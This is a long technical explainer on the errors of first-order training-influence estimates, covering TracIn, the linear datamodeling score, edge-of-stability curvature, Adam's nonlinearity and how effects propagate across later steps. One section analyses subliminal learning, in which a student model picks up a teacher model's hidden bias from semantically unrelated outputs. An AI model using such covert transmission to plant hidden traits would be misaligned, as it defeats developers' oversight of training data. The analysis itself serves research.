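# Errors of first-order training influence estimates, and how effects accumulate over many training steps

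## What training influence is and how estimates of it are checked

Training influence is the change in a machine-learning model's behaviour that comes from a training example, or from a group of examples. An image classifier that never saw two hundred particular photographs of dogs behaves a little differently from one that did, and the size of that difference, on some chosen output, is the photographs' influence. The field goes by several names, among them training data attribution and data valuation, and it is older than deep learning. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) recount in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, it began with statisticians who wanted to know how far a single outlier could bend a fitted regression line. (For ordinary least squares, arbitrarily far.)

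The direct way to measure influence is to change the data and train again. This requires an extra training run for each example, which is infeasible for a dataset of millions, so practical methods estimate influence instead. Most of these estimates are first-order, meaning they use only the first derivative, so doubling the change in the data doubles the predicted effect.

Influence scores can help developers find harmful training data, such as examples that are wrongly labelled or deliberately poisoned. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, improved classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs by deleting the training images they estimated to be harmful. Developers also use the scores to select data before or during training, and to trace a model's behaviour to the training data behind it. For instance, Park, Georgiev and colleagues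 (2023), in *TRAK*, searched for the training text behind facts that a language model had learned.

### What happens in a training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z. For a language model it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases, and gradient descent moves θ a short way in the opposite direction. Going through the whole dataset for every such move would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore draws a small batch of examples at each step t, the minibatch Bₜ, and applies the update

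θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ηₜ / |Bₜ|) · Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ; θₜ), with the sum over the examples i in Bₜ.

Here |Bₜ| is the number of examples in the minibatch and ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A training run repeats this step T times, and each full pass through the data is an epoch. Most large models are trained with optimizers from the Adam family, which also keep running averages of the gradient and of its square. They use these averages to rescale each parameter's step, so the update is not proportional to the current gradient.

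The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how fast the gradient changes as θ moves, and is informally called "curvature". Curvature is a large part of why influence is hard to compute. Dropping one example at step 10 slightly changes θ at step 11, which slightly changes the gradient of every later minibatch.

### Data weights and the straight-line estimate

Removing a training example i can be expressed as a change to its data weight wᵢ, which multiplies the example's loss during training. A weight of 1 keeps the example, 0 removes it, and values in between are also valid. If everything else about the run is fixed (the starting parameters, the order of the minibatches, the optimizer), the list of weights w determines the trained model. It therefore also determines the target, the model output whose change is of interest, usually the loss on a held-out example. In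 *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) write the target as a function f(w) of the weights used in training. The original run gives f(1), with every weight at 1, and finding f at any other w takes another training run.

The first-order Taylor estimate avoids that run by following the slope at the original dataset:

f(w) ≈ f(1) + ∇f(1) · (w − 1).

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(1) corresponds to one training example and is the rate at which the target changes as that example's weight increases. Statisticians call this gradient the influence function, though the classical formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. Removing example i lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the target is minus the i-th entry.

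A first-order estimate relies on the assumptions that the slope for an example stays the same as its weight goes from 1 to 0, and that this slope does not depend on which other examples are present. Under the second assumption, the effect of a group is the sum of its members' effects. Park and colleagues note that this additivity and the first-order Taylor approximation are the same assumption.

Linearization error is the difference between the true effect and a correctly computed first-order estimate. A method can also be wrong because it miscalculates ∇f(1), for example by leaving out the later training steps or by assuming plain SGD when the run used Adam. Computing the derivative more accurately fixes these mistakes but doesn't change the linearization error.

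### Four questions that sound like one

"What did this example do to the model?" has at least four readings.

The effect of a single update is the change in the target from just before the step to just after it. TracIn, a widely used attribution method, adds up estimates of this change over training.

One can ask how the finished model would differ if the example had been missing from that one update, with the rest of the recorded run replayed unchanged. This is single-occurrence removal. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, call its effect trajectory-specific leave-one-out and define it as the final loss with the example missing minus the final loss of the original run. A positive value thus means that the example was helping. (Readers of that paper should watch the signs, because its definition of ordinary leave-one-out subtracts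 the other way round.)

The leave-one-out effect is the change that results from retraining without the example at all. With the same starting parameters and the same minibatches, this matches the effect of removing a single occurrence when training lasts one epoch, as it often does for large language models. Over ten epochs, leave-one-out retraining removes ten occurrences instead of one. If the retraining also uses a new random seed, the result describes the training procedure on average rather than the particular model being studied.

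One can also ask how a group of training examples affects the model. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that for about half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images out of 50,000 was enough to make the model misclassify the test image. A group's effect may differ from the sum of its members' separate effects, and the difference is called the interaction.

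A toy training run shows how much the answers can differ. The model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0, and its loss on an example with value a is ½(θ − a)². With a learning rate of 0.5 and a batch size of one, each update moves θ halfway towards a. The training set consists of A, with value 8, and B, with value 4, and the model trains on them in the order A, B, A, B. The target is the loss on a held-out example with value 8. In the original run, θ goes from 0 to 4, 4, 6 and finally 5, so the target ends at 4.5.

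| Change to the data | Final θ | Target | True change | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing from the first update only | 4.5 | 6.125 | +1.625 | +1.5 |
| A missing throughout | 3 | 12.5 | +8 | +4.5 |
| B missing throughout | 6 | 2 | −2.5 | −3 |
| A and B both missing | 0 | 32 | +27.5 | +1.5 |

The first update, on A, lowers the target from 32 to 8, a fall of 24. Leaving A out of that update raises the target at the end of the run by only 1.625, because the later steps make up most of the difference. So 24 is the exact immediate effect of the update, but it overestimates the effect of single-occurrence removal by a factor of nearly fifteen.

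The estimates in the last column use the exact derivative, so their differences from the true effects are entirely linearization error. The errors are small for the single occurrence and for B. For A the estimate is little more than half the true effect, and for the pair it is useless, because it adds the separate estimates of 4.5 and −3. Removing both examples leaves no training at all, so this is an extreme test. The linear estimate is close for a smaller change. Lowering A's weight from 1 to 0.9 raises the target by 0.477, and the estimate is 0.45.

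In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) compared influence-function estimates for real neural networks with leave-one-out retraining and found poor agreement. The same estimates agreed well with a different quantity, which is roughly how an already trained network changes when it is adjusted to stop fitting the example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. Most of the disagreement with retraining came from the difference between these two quantities, and comparatively little came from linearization.

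Some estimators are also unable, by construction, to measure certain effects. Wang and colleagues point out that an influence function computed from the final model gives two identical examples the same score, even if the run used one at the start and the other near the end. Removing only the early occurrence can have quite a different effect from removing only the late one.

### Checking an estimate against retraining

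The most direct way to check an estimate is to make the change to training and measure its effect. Hara and colleagues shrank their training sets to 200 examples so that they could rerun SGD without each one in turn. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests estimates of the effect of removing a single occurrence of an example by replaying recorded runs, on models up to the size of Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. Other checks take less compute but are weaker. One is to judge whether the top-scoring examples seem relevant, though Park and colleagues warn that two images can look alike without one having much influence on how the model treats the other. Another is to count how many mislabelled examples a method catches, which measures how useful the method is for that task but little else.

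Given a list of true effects and a list of predicted ones, the usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each number by its rank in its own list and correlates the ranks. With n pairs and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and values near 0 mean that the two orders have little to do with each other.

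For groups, the standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. It takes four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record the target.
3. For each subset, predict the target by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the recorded and the predicted values. For a whole test set, repeat this for each test example and average.

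Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 models are needed. Training that many is feasible for a small image classifier but not for a frontier language model.

A good attribution method can still get a low LDS, because two models trained on the same subset with different random seeds give different targets, and no attribution score can predict that part of the variation. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) quantifies the effect. Let λ be the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. If each recorded target is an average over R retrainings, seed variation divides the ordinary (Pearson) correlation by √(1 + λ/R). The median estimate of λ was 3.43 for a small network on CIFAR-10. At that ratio, a perfect predictor of the average outcome would score only about 0.48 against single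 retrainings and about 0.77 against averages of five. For a BERT language model on a question-answering dataset, λ was 0.19, so the correlation shrinks much less. LDS values from different datasets, or from papers that averaged over different numbers of seeds, are therefore not directly comparable. Vary and colleagues correct for this by training at least two models per subset, estimating the seed variance from how much their results differ, and subtracting it.

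A high LDS has its own gap: it contains no information about magnitude. Suppose that removing five groups of examples changes the target as follows, and that two methods, P and Q, try to predict the changes (all the numbers are invented):

| Group removed | True change | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 7.0 | 0.05 |
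| 5 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 0.10 |

Method P has a perfect rank correlation of 1, but all its predictions are at least sixteen times too large. Method Q ranks two pairs of neighbouring groups in the wrong order, so its correlation is 0.8, but its mean absolute error is 0.008, compared with 3.7 for P. Subtracting 10 from all of P's predictions would leave its correlation at 1, even though the prediction for every group would then have the wrong sign.

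When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted against true losses, the predictions of two leading methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, had the wrong order of magnitude, and they had to rescale the predictions to fit them on the same axes. Someone looking for the thousand most harmful examples needs only the correct ranking, but predicting whether deleting those examples will remove a behaviour also requires the size of the effect. For that use, the check has to include an absolute measure, such as the mean absolute error or the root-mean-square error in the target's own units.

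LDS also tests only sums of individual scores. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give an example with four groups of data in two pairs, where training succeeds only if it includes at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, all four groups deserve the same score, so every choice of two groups gets the same predicted outcome, but four of the six possible choices succeed and two fail. With identical predictions, the rank correlation is undefined. No better set of individual scores would help, because the outcome depends on the combination of groups.

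## The effect of a single gradient step

Most first-order methods start from an estimate of what one update does. Let z be the training example in that update and z′ the held-out example whose loss is the target. Write g for the gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) and u for the gradient ∇ℓ(z′; θ), both at the current parameters. One SGD step with learning rate η moves the parameters by −ηg. Over a short enough distance the target is close to a straight line with slope u, so

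ℓ(z′; θ − ηg) − ℓ(z′; θ) ≈ −η u·g.

The dot product u·g multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the results. If it is positive, a step that lowers the loss on z should also lower the loss on z′, and if it is negative, the step should raise the loss on z′. It is near zero when the two examples move the parameters in unrelated directions.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which uses this per-step formula with the sign reversed, so that a helpful example gets a positive score. In a minibatch of b examples, the step uses the average gradient, so TracIn gives each example a score of (1/b)·η u·g.

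The argument for the formula is that its error is of order η², and the learning rate η is usually small. Garima and colleagues checked this on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, they compared the estimated change in loss at each step with the actual change, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978. The agreement is good, but Pearson correlation, like rank correlation, does not test whether the estimates have the right size. They chose lower learning rates and larger batches for their experiments on this model, which favours a linear approximation.

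### The second-order term

Taylor's formula also gives the next term:

ℓ(z′; θ − ηg) − ℓ(z′; θ) = −η u·g + ½η² gᵀHg + terms of order η³ and above.

Here H is the Hessian of the target, and gᵀHg is the squared length of g times the target's curvature in the direction of g.

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and its training loss and target loss are both ½aθ², with a = 10 and θ = 1. The loss starts at 5, its gradient is aθ = 10, and its second derivative is a = 10. The first-order estimate of the change in loss from one gradient step with learning rate η is −η · 10 · 10 = −100η.

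| Learning rate η | θ after the step | First-order estimate | True change | Truth ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −10 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | −1 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.5 | −25 | +6.25 | −0.25 |

The last column is always 1 − ηa/2. At η = 0.1, the step lands on the minimum, where the slope is zero, but the estimate assumes that the starting slope of 10 holds for the whole step. At η = 0.2, the step overshoots to a point on the other side of the minimum where the loss is the same as at the start. For larger η, the loss increases, so the estimate has the wrong sign. The second-order term, 500η², accounts for the whole error because the loss is exactly quadratic.

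A first-order estimate can be off by a factor of two even at a reasonable learning rate. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) reviews the "descent lemma" of classical optimization, which guarantees that a gradient step lowers the loss if η is below 2 divided by the maximum curvature. The guarantee is strongest at 1 divided by the maximum curvature, which is η = 0.1 in the example.

The second-order term tends to be large when the learning rate is high, when g is long, or when the target curves sharply along g. If z and z′ are the same example, the length of g cancels out, and the ratio of the actual change to the estimate is 1 minus half of η times the curvature along g, ignoring higher-order terms. For two different examples, the relative error can also be large because u·g is tiny. If the two gradients are exactly perpendicular, the estimate is zero, but the target still changes by about ½η²gᵀHg.

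The formula also differs from the derivative with respect to a data weight. The formula estimates the effect of adding the whole step to the model before the step, so it uses the target's gradient at that point. The derivative is taken at the run as it happened, with z at weight 1, so it uses the target's gradient after the step. At η = 0.01 in the example, the gradient is 10 before the step and 9 after it, so the formula gives an effect of −1 and the derivative gives −0.9. The true effect is −0.95, halfway between them. At η = 0.1, the estimates are −10 and 0, and the true effect is again halfway between them, at −5.

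### The edge of stability

The value η = 0.2 in the table is 2/a, and training often runs close to this threshold. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step. They tracked the largest eigenvalue of the training loss's Hessian, called the sharpness, which measures the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value.

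On a quadratic with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. If a is below the threshold 2/η, this factor is between −1 and 1, so the distance shrinks. Above the threshold, every step lands further away on the opposite side of the minimum. Real networks start to diverge in this way and then recover. In one experiment with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to 200, the parameters started to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the training loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss then continued to fall, but unevenly.

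A lower learning rate would avoid the threshold, but training would take many more steps. For VGG, a standard image network, Cohen and colleagues calculated that staying below the threshold throughout would take at least 16,622 steps. With η = 0.16, the network finished training in 329 steps.

Where the curvature is 2/η, the ratio of the true change to the estimate is zero. The first-order estimate predicts a large decrease in loss along the sharpest direction, but the step lands on the other side of the minimum, where the loss is the same. Adding a second parameter φ with curvature 0.1 to the example shows how this affects the total. The loss is then ½·10·θ² + ½·0.1·φ². For a step from θ = 1 and φ = 10 with η = 0.2, the estimated change is −20.2, of which −20 comes from θ. The true change is −0.198, all of it from φ, for which the estimate of −0.2 is almost exactly right. Influence scores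 for such a step would mostly reflect how examples push θ, even though the change in θ does not reduce the loss.

Including the second-order term corrects the estimate for this step, but a quadratic model still can't describe a long run at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues note that gradient descent on the local quadratic approximation would quickly diverge, whereas training on the real loss keeps making progress. Later papers try to explain this behavior. *Self-Stabilization* describes the rise in sharpness as an alignment, in which the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness for most of training. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function with the same behavior and explains, for a large region around its minima, why training ends with the sharpness just below 2/η.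 *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold from a recurrence between consecutive steps.

All of this is clearest for full-batch training. Under minibatch SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and both large steps and small batches push it lower. Even so, Cohen and colleagues found that SGD updates sometimes raise the expected training loss (averaged over the possible minibatches) when a smaller step from the same point would have lowered it. The first-order estimate of that expected change is −η times the squared length of the full gradient, which is never positive, so the estimate has the wrong sign on those steps. The error for a held-out target depends on that target's own Hessian, so its estimates suffer only to the extent that it curves sharply in the same directions as the training loss.

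### Examples in the same minibatch

In an SGD step the examples' gradients simply add, so each example's contribution to the movement of the parameters is well defined. The effect on the target doesn't divide up so neatly. For a minibatch with gradients g₁, …, g_b, and with the factor 1/b absorbed into η, the second-order term is

½η² Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢᵀHgⱼ.

The terms with i ≠ j belong to pairs of examples and to neither member alone.

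Suppose the minibatch contains two copies of the scalar example and the learning rate is 0.1, so each copy moves θ by −0.5. Together they take θ from 1 to 0 and lower the loss by 5. If one copy is removed and the other still moves θ by −0.5, θ stops at 0.5 and the loss falls by 3.75. The copies' separate effects on the loss add up to −7.5, but their joint effect is −5, so the interaction is +2.5. The first-order estimate of each copy's effect is −5. Removing one copy raises the loss after the step by 1.25, a quarter of the estimated 5.

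A larger minibatch does not eliminate the relative error of the first-order estimate. In a minibatch of b examples, each example's gradient has weight 1/b in the step, so the second-order term that involves only that gradient shrinks as 1/b². The second-order term for its interaction with the rest of the batch shrinks only as 1/b, the same rate as the example's first-order effect.

This is why Garima and colleagues define an exact version of TracIn only for updates on one example at a time. With a minibatch, they say, there is no obvious way to share the actual change in loss among its members. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, share it by means of the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. An example's Shapley value is its average effect when it joins a subset of the other examples, with equal weight for each subset size. Computing this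 directly would mean trying every subset of the batch. With the second-order Taylor formula in place of the true loss change, it reduces to

φ(z) = −η u·g + ½η² gᵀH Σⱼ gⱼ,

where the sum runs over the whole minibatch, including z. In effect, the formula splits each pair's interaction equally between its two members. The first term alone is the TracIn formula with its sign reversed. The second lowers the credit for an example when the batch contains others like it. For the two copies above it gives −5 + 2.5 = −2.5 each, which adds up to the true change of −5. The rule is a fair division of the total, however, and not a prediction of what removing one copy would do (+1.25).

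In-Run Data Shapley computes these values during training and adds them up over the steps. This is efficient because, in a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and an error signal, both of which backpropagation already computes. The dot product of two such gradients is the product of two much smaller dot products, so one backward pass over the minibatch and the held-out example is enough for all the first-order terms. The second-order terms need only one more pass, because the vector H Σⱼ gⱼ is the same for every example. On a single A100 GPU, the first-order version ran about as fast as ordinary training and the second-order version about half as fast.

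Wang, Mittal and colleagues also measured the approximation error for single training steps on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They drew 20 random subsets of a minibatch, computed the loss change that each subset's update would cause, and compared this change with the two approximations.

| Learning rate | First-order relative error | Second-order relative error |
|---|---|---|
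| 10⁻³ | generally below 5% | generally below 2% |
| 10⁻⁴ | generally below 10% | generally below 4% |

The relative error grows as the learning rate shrinks, although in theory a tenfold smaller step should have about a tenth of the first-order relative error. The paper attributes this to numerical error and to the smaller change in the loss, which inflates the relative error because it is the denominator. The smaller denominator can't fully explain the pattern, since the Taylor error should shrink even faster than the loss change. Rounding error could explain it, because it need not shrink with the step. If so, the figures at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ reflect arithmetic precision more than curvature. They also exclude the most extreme 20% of cases, because the relative error becomes very large when the true change is close to zero.

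Adding the second-order term made little difference to the ranking of training text. In one test, GPT-4 wrote passages on topics similar to those of chosen training passages, and the researchers checked where each original ranked among about 320,000 pieces of training text. The average rank was 145.6 with the first-order scores and 141.6 with the second-order scores. Both versions assume plain SGD steps, but the GPT-2 run used AdamW, a variant of Adam. The measured errors therefore describe a hypothetical SGD step from the same parameters, not the step AdamW took.

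### Why Adam's step is not linear in a gradient

With m for Adam's running average of the gradient and v for that of its square, one step for a single parameter is:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ are numbers slightly below 1, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Early in training, Adam also rescales m and v to correct for both starting at zero.

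Adam's step has the gradient g in the numerator and g squared inside the denominator, so doubling g does not double the step. The extreme case is the first step of a run, when m equals g and √v equals the absolute value of g after the rescaling, so the parameter moves downhill by η however large the gradient is. In the scalar example with η = 0.1, Adam moves θ from 1 to 0.9 and the loss falls by 0.95. Multiplying the slope by the actual movement gives a close estimate of −1, but the SGD formula gives −10. If the minibatch holds two copies of the example, dropping one halves the gradient but does not change this first step.

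Later in a run, v mostly reflects past gradients, and Adam comes closer to SGD with a separate learning rate for each parameter. The approximation is worst for examples with unusually large gradients. Suppose that m is 0 and v is 1 for some parameter, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. A gradient of 1 then moves the parameter by 0.1η, and a gradient of 10 moves it by 0.41η, a fourfold increase for a tenfold larger gradient. For SGD, dropping an example from the batch has the same effect as shifting the parameters by that example's share of the step. Deng and colleagues explain that this equivalence fails for AdamW because of the squared gradients in the denominator. (They also found that attribution formulas made for SGD lose accuracy on AdamW runs.)

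*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), a method for choosing fine-tuning data, adapts the single-step formula to Adam. It first runs a short warm-up on a random 5% of the data to get realistic values of Adam's stored averages, m and v. It then puts the gradient of each candidate example z into Adam's formula with these averages to get Γ(z, θ), the direction in which Adam would move if z alone made up the next batch. The first-order estimate of the change in the target is −η u·Γ(z, θ), compared with −η u·g for SGD.

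This handles the nonlinearity correctly for one example, but not for a batch. The LESS paper says that interactions within a batch must be negligible for the first-order approximation to be accurate, and that a batch formula for Adam follows as easily as the one for SGD. The second claim seems hasty, because an SGD step on a batch is the average of the steps on each example, but Adam's Γ for the average gradient generally differs from the average of the separate Γs.

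The final LESS score replaces the dot product with a cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of both vectors, so it can rank examples but does not predict how much the loss will change. Xia and colleagues made this change because dot products favoured short training answers, which tend to have longer gradients. Models fine-tuned on data selected with the Adam version averaged 50.5 on three benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for the SGD version and 46.0 for random data. The SGD version scored slightly higher than the Adam version on one of the three. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) also describes the score as a first-order approximation of Adam's dynamics.

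*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) holds the optimizer's stored averages fixed when defining what a group of examples contributes to a step, and linearizes the effect of the current gradient on v. This makes contributions additive again and allows a version of the SGD method's efficient computation. The paper reports a correlation above 0.99 with true marginal contributions, but the additivity comes from the approximation, not from Adam itself.

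### Subliminal learning as a single-step result

A theorem about language models uses the same kind of estimate. It concerns subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered and named in 2025. According to the summary in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), a "student" model fine-tuned on the outputs of a "teacher" model acquires the teacher's hidden biases, even when the outputs are unrelated to them in meaning. For example, a student fine-tuned on sequences of numbers can acquire the teacher's preference for a particular animal. Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student "in a direction aligned with the teacher", as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) puts it.

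A short derivation for squared error shows where the conditions come in. Teacher and student start from the same parameters θ₀. The teacher takes a small step to θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is a downhill direction for some loss L, such as a loss that rewards the animal preference. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on some input, taken at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs on that input have changed by εJΔ. The student now takes one gradient step, with learning rate η, to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's. That step is

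δ = ηε JᵀJΔ, and so δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖².

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step δ never points against the teacher's step Δ, whatever the input. If Δ is the negative gradient of L, the student's step changes L by −δ·Δ to first order, so L never increases to that order. The change is zero when the teacher's step leaves the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged to first order.

The proof in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needs a "sufficiently small" step for the same reason as every other estimate here. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by ‖δ‖² − 2ε δ·Δ, so it shrinks when the second term is larger than the first, which happens if the step is short enough. Under the linear approximation of the outputs, and provided JΔ is not zero, any learning rate below 2/λ is small enough, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of JᵀJ. In that approximation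 JᵀJ is the curvature of the student's imitation loss, so this is again the threshold of 2 divided by the curvature.

The theorem covers a single gradient step, but fine-tuning in the experiments takes many. After the first step, the student is no longer at θ₀ and its derivatives J have changed, and the proof does not bound the error that builds up. The theorem also gives only the direction of the effect. It does not establish whether the movement is large enough to change which animal a model names, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that transfer varies greatly from one animal to another. Language-model students also usually learn from sampled text, which carries less information than the full outputs used in the derivation.

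In the theorem, a shared initialization is sufficient for transfer, but papers disagree about whether it is necessary in practice. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialized models, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that a shared initialization is required. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varies the ingredients of pretraining separately and reports transfer without a shared initialization, even between different architectures. Such transfer is compatible with the theorem but needs another explanation.

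Reports also disagree about whether subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. *Subliminal Steering* cites a claim that it does, because SGD failed to pass on the bias, and a later report of transfer under plain SGD. The theorem can't resolve this disagreement either, because the first gradient descent step can be aligned whether or not training ends in a visible change.

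## How later steps change an early effect

TracIn applies the single-step formula each time the run uses an example z, and adds up the estimated reductions in held-out loss to get z's score for the whole run. In an idealized version, each update uses one example and the exact change in loss replaces the estimate. The scores of all the training examples then add up to the total fall in held-out loss over the run, so they divide an observed change among the updates that produced it. Garima and colleagues prove this equality by noting that every step's change belongs to exactly one example, so the intermediate losses cancel in the sum.

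Evaluating the formula at every step requires the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses a handful of saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(z; θ₍ₖ₎) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ₍ₖ₎).

Here θ₍ₖ₎ denotes the parameters at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the learning rate between checkpoints k − 1 and k. The formula treats training as visiting each example once between checkpoints. The estimated influence depends on which checkpoint is used. Garima and colleagues mislabelled a tenth of CIFAR-10 and looked for the errors among the examples with the highest estimated influence on their own loss. They found more of the mislabelled deer and frogs with the 30th checkpoint and more of the mislabelled trucks with the 150th, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. In their digit classifier, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full sum better than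 the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

Even the idealized score can differ from the effect of removing an example from training. In the toy run described earlier, the model trains on A (value 8) and B (value 4) in the order A, B, A, B, and the target falls from 32 to 4.5. A's idealized score is 24 + 6 = 30 and B's is −2.5, which add up to the observed drop of 27.5. Retraining without A raises the final target by only 8. Retraining without B lowers it by 2.5, which matches B's score. They match only because the one B update that moved θ was the last step of the run, so no later step could alter its effect.

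Linearization error does not cause A's discrepancy, since the idealized score uses exact changes. The discrepancy would remain even if the target were linear, for instance θ itself. The first update on A raises θ by 4, exactly as the first-order formula predicts, yet leaving it out lowers the final θ by only 0.5. Each of the three later updates moves θ halfway towards an example's value, which halves the gap between the runs with and without the first update.

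Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, trace the problem to an additive assumption in TracIn. If training changes at one step, TracIn's sum contains only one term, even though every later step then starts from different parameters and computes a different gradient. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, likewise object that TracIn approximates something other than the leave-one-out effect. Garima and colleagues regard the difference as an advantage. If a dataset contains several copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal, but a method that divides up the loss change still credits each copy. This is reasonable for assigning credit, but it does not help predict the result of a deletion.

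### The propagation product

Let θₜ be the parameters of the recorded run at step t, and θₜ + δₜ those of a replay that dropped example z from the minibatch at step s. From step s + 1 onwards both runs use the same minibatches. If Lₜ is the average loss on minibatch Bₜ, SGD changes the gap between the two runs as follows:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηₜ [∇Lₜ(θₜ + δₜ) − ∇Lₜ(θₜ)] ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ.

Here, I is the identity matrix and Hₜ is the Hessian of the training loss on the minibatch, whereas H in the previous section was the target's Hessian. The only approximation replaces the change in the gradient with Hₜδₜ, and it is exact when the loss is quadratic.

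The gap starts at (η_s/|B_s|) ∇ℓ(z; θ_s), the piece of the update that the replay left out. Each later step multiplies it by another factor of I − ηH. The dot product with u_T, the target's gradient at the end of the run, then gives the estimated change in the target:

(η_s/|B_s|) · u_Tᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1}) ∇ℓ(z; θ_s).

Hara and colleagues derived this estimate in 2019. They called the true gap in the parameters SGD-influence, and later papers also use that name for the formula. For the first update on A in the toy run, the starting gap is 0.5 × (−8) = −4, the three later steps multiply it by 0.5³, and the target's final gradient is −3. The estimated effect is therefore (−4) × 0.125 × (−3) = 1.5. The true effect is 1.625, and the difference of 0.125 comes entirely from the target's curvature, since the propagation is exact here.

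Hₜ is large, with as many rows and columns as the model has parameters. Hara and colleagues avoid building it by working backwards through training. They start with u_T, and at each step from the last to the first they subtract ηₜHₜu from the current vector u. Automatic differentiation can compute the product Hₜu without forming Hₜ. When the sweep reaches a minibatch, a dot product between u and each example's gradient gives that example's estimate, so one sweep covers the whole training set for one target. The method requires a stored copy of the parameters from every step.

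They repeated their leave-one-out test on 200-example training sets with 100 random draws of the data. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of examples appear in the same order in both lists. They used an influence function computed from the final model as a baseline.

| Model and dataset | SGD-influence formula | Influence function |
|---|---|---|
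| Logistic regression, census records (Adult) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression, newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression, handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Small neural network, census records (Adult) | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Small neural network, newsgroup posts | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Small neural network, handwritten digits | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The drop from logistic regression to a network with two layers of eight units is large. The test is also lenient, because its "true" values were the real parameter gaps multiplied by u_T, which omits the target's curvature.

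A replay also holds the later data fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that in all this work, removing an occurrence changes the path of the parameters but not the distribution of future data. If the learner's behaviour determines what data it receives next, a replay misses part of the effect, however accurately one computes the product.

### Fading, growth and reversal

With one parameter and constant curvature h, each step multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh, so after n steps the gap is (1 − ηh)ⁿ times its original size.

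| ηh | Factor per step | Share of the gap left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 60% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| −0.01 | 1.01 | 164% |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 11,700% |
| 2 | −1 | 100%, with the sign changing at every step |

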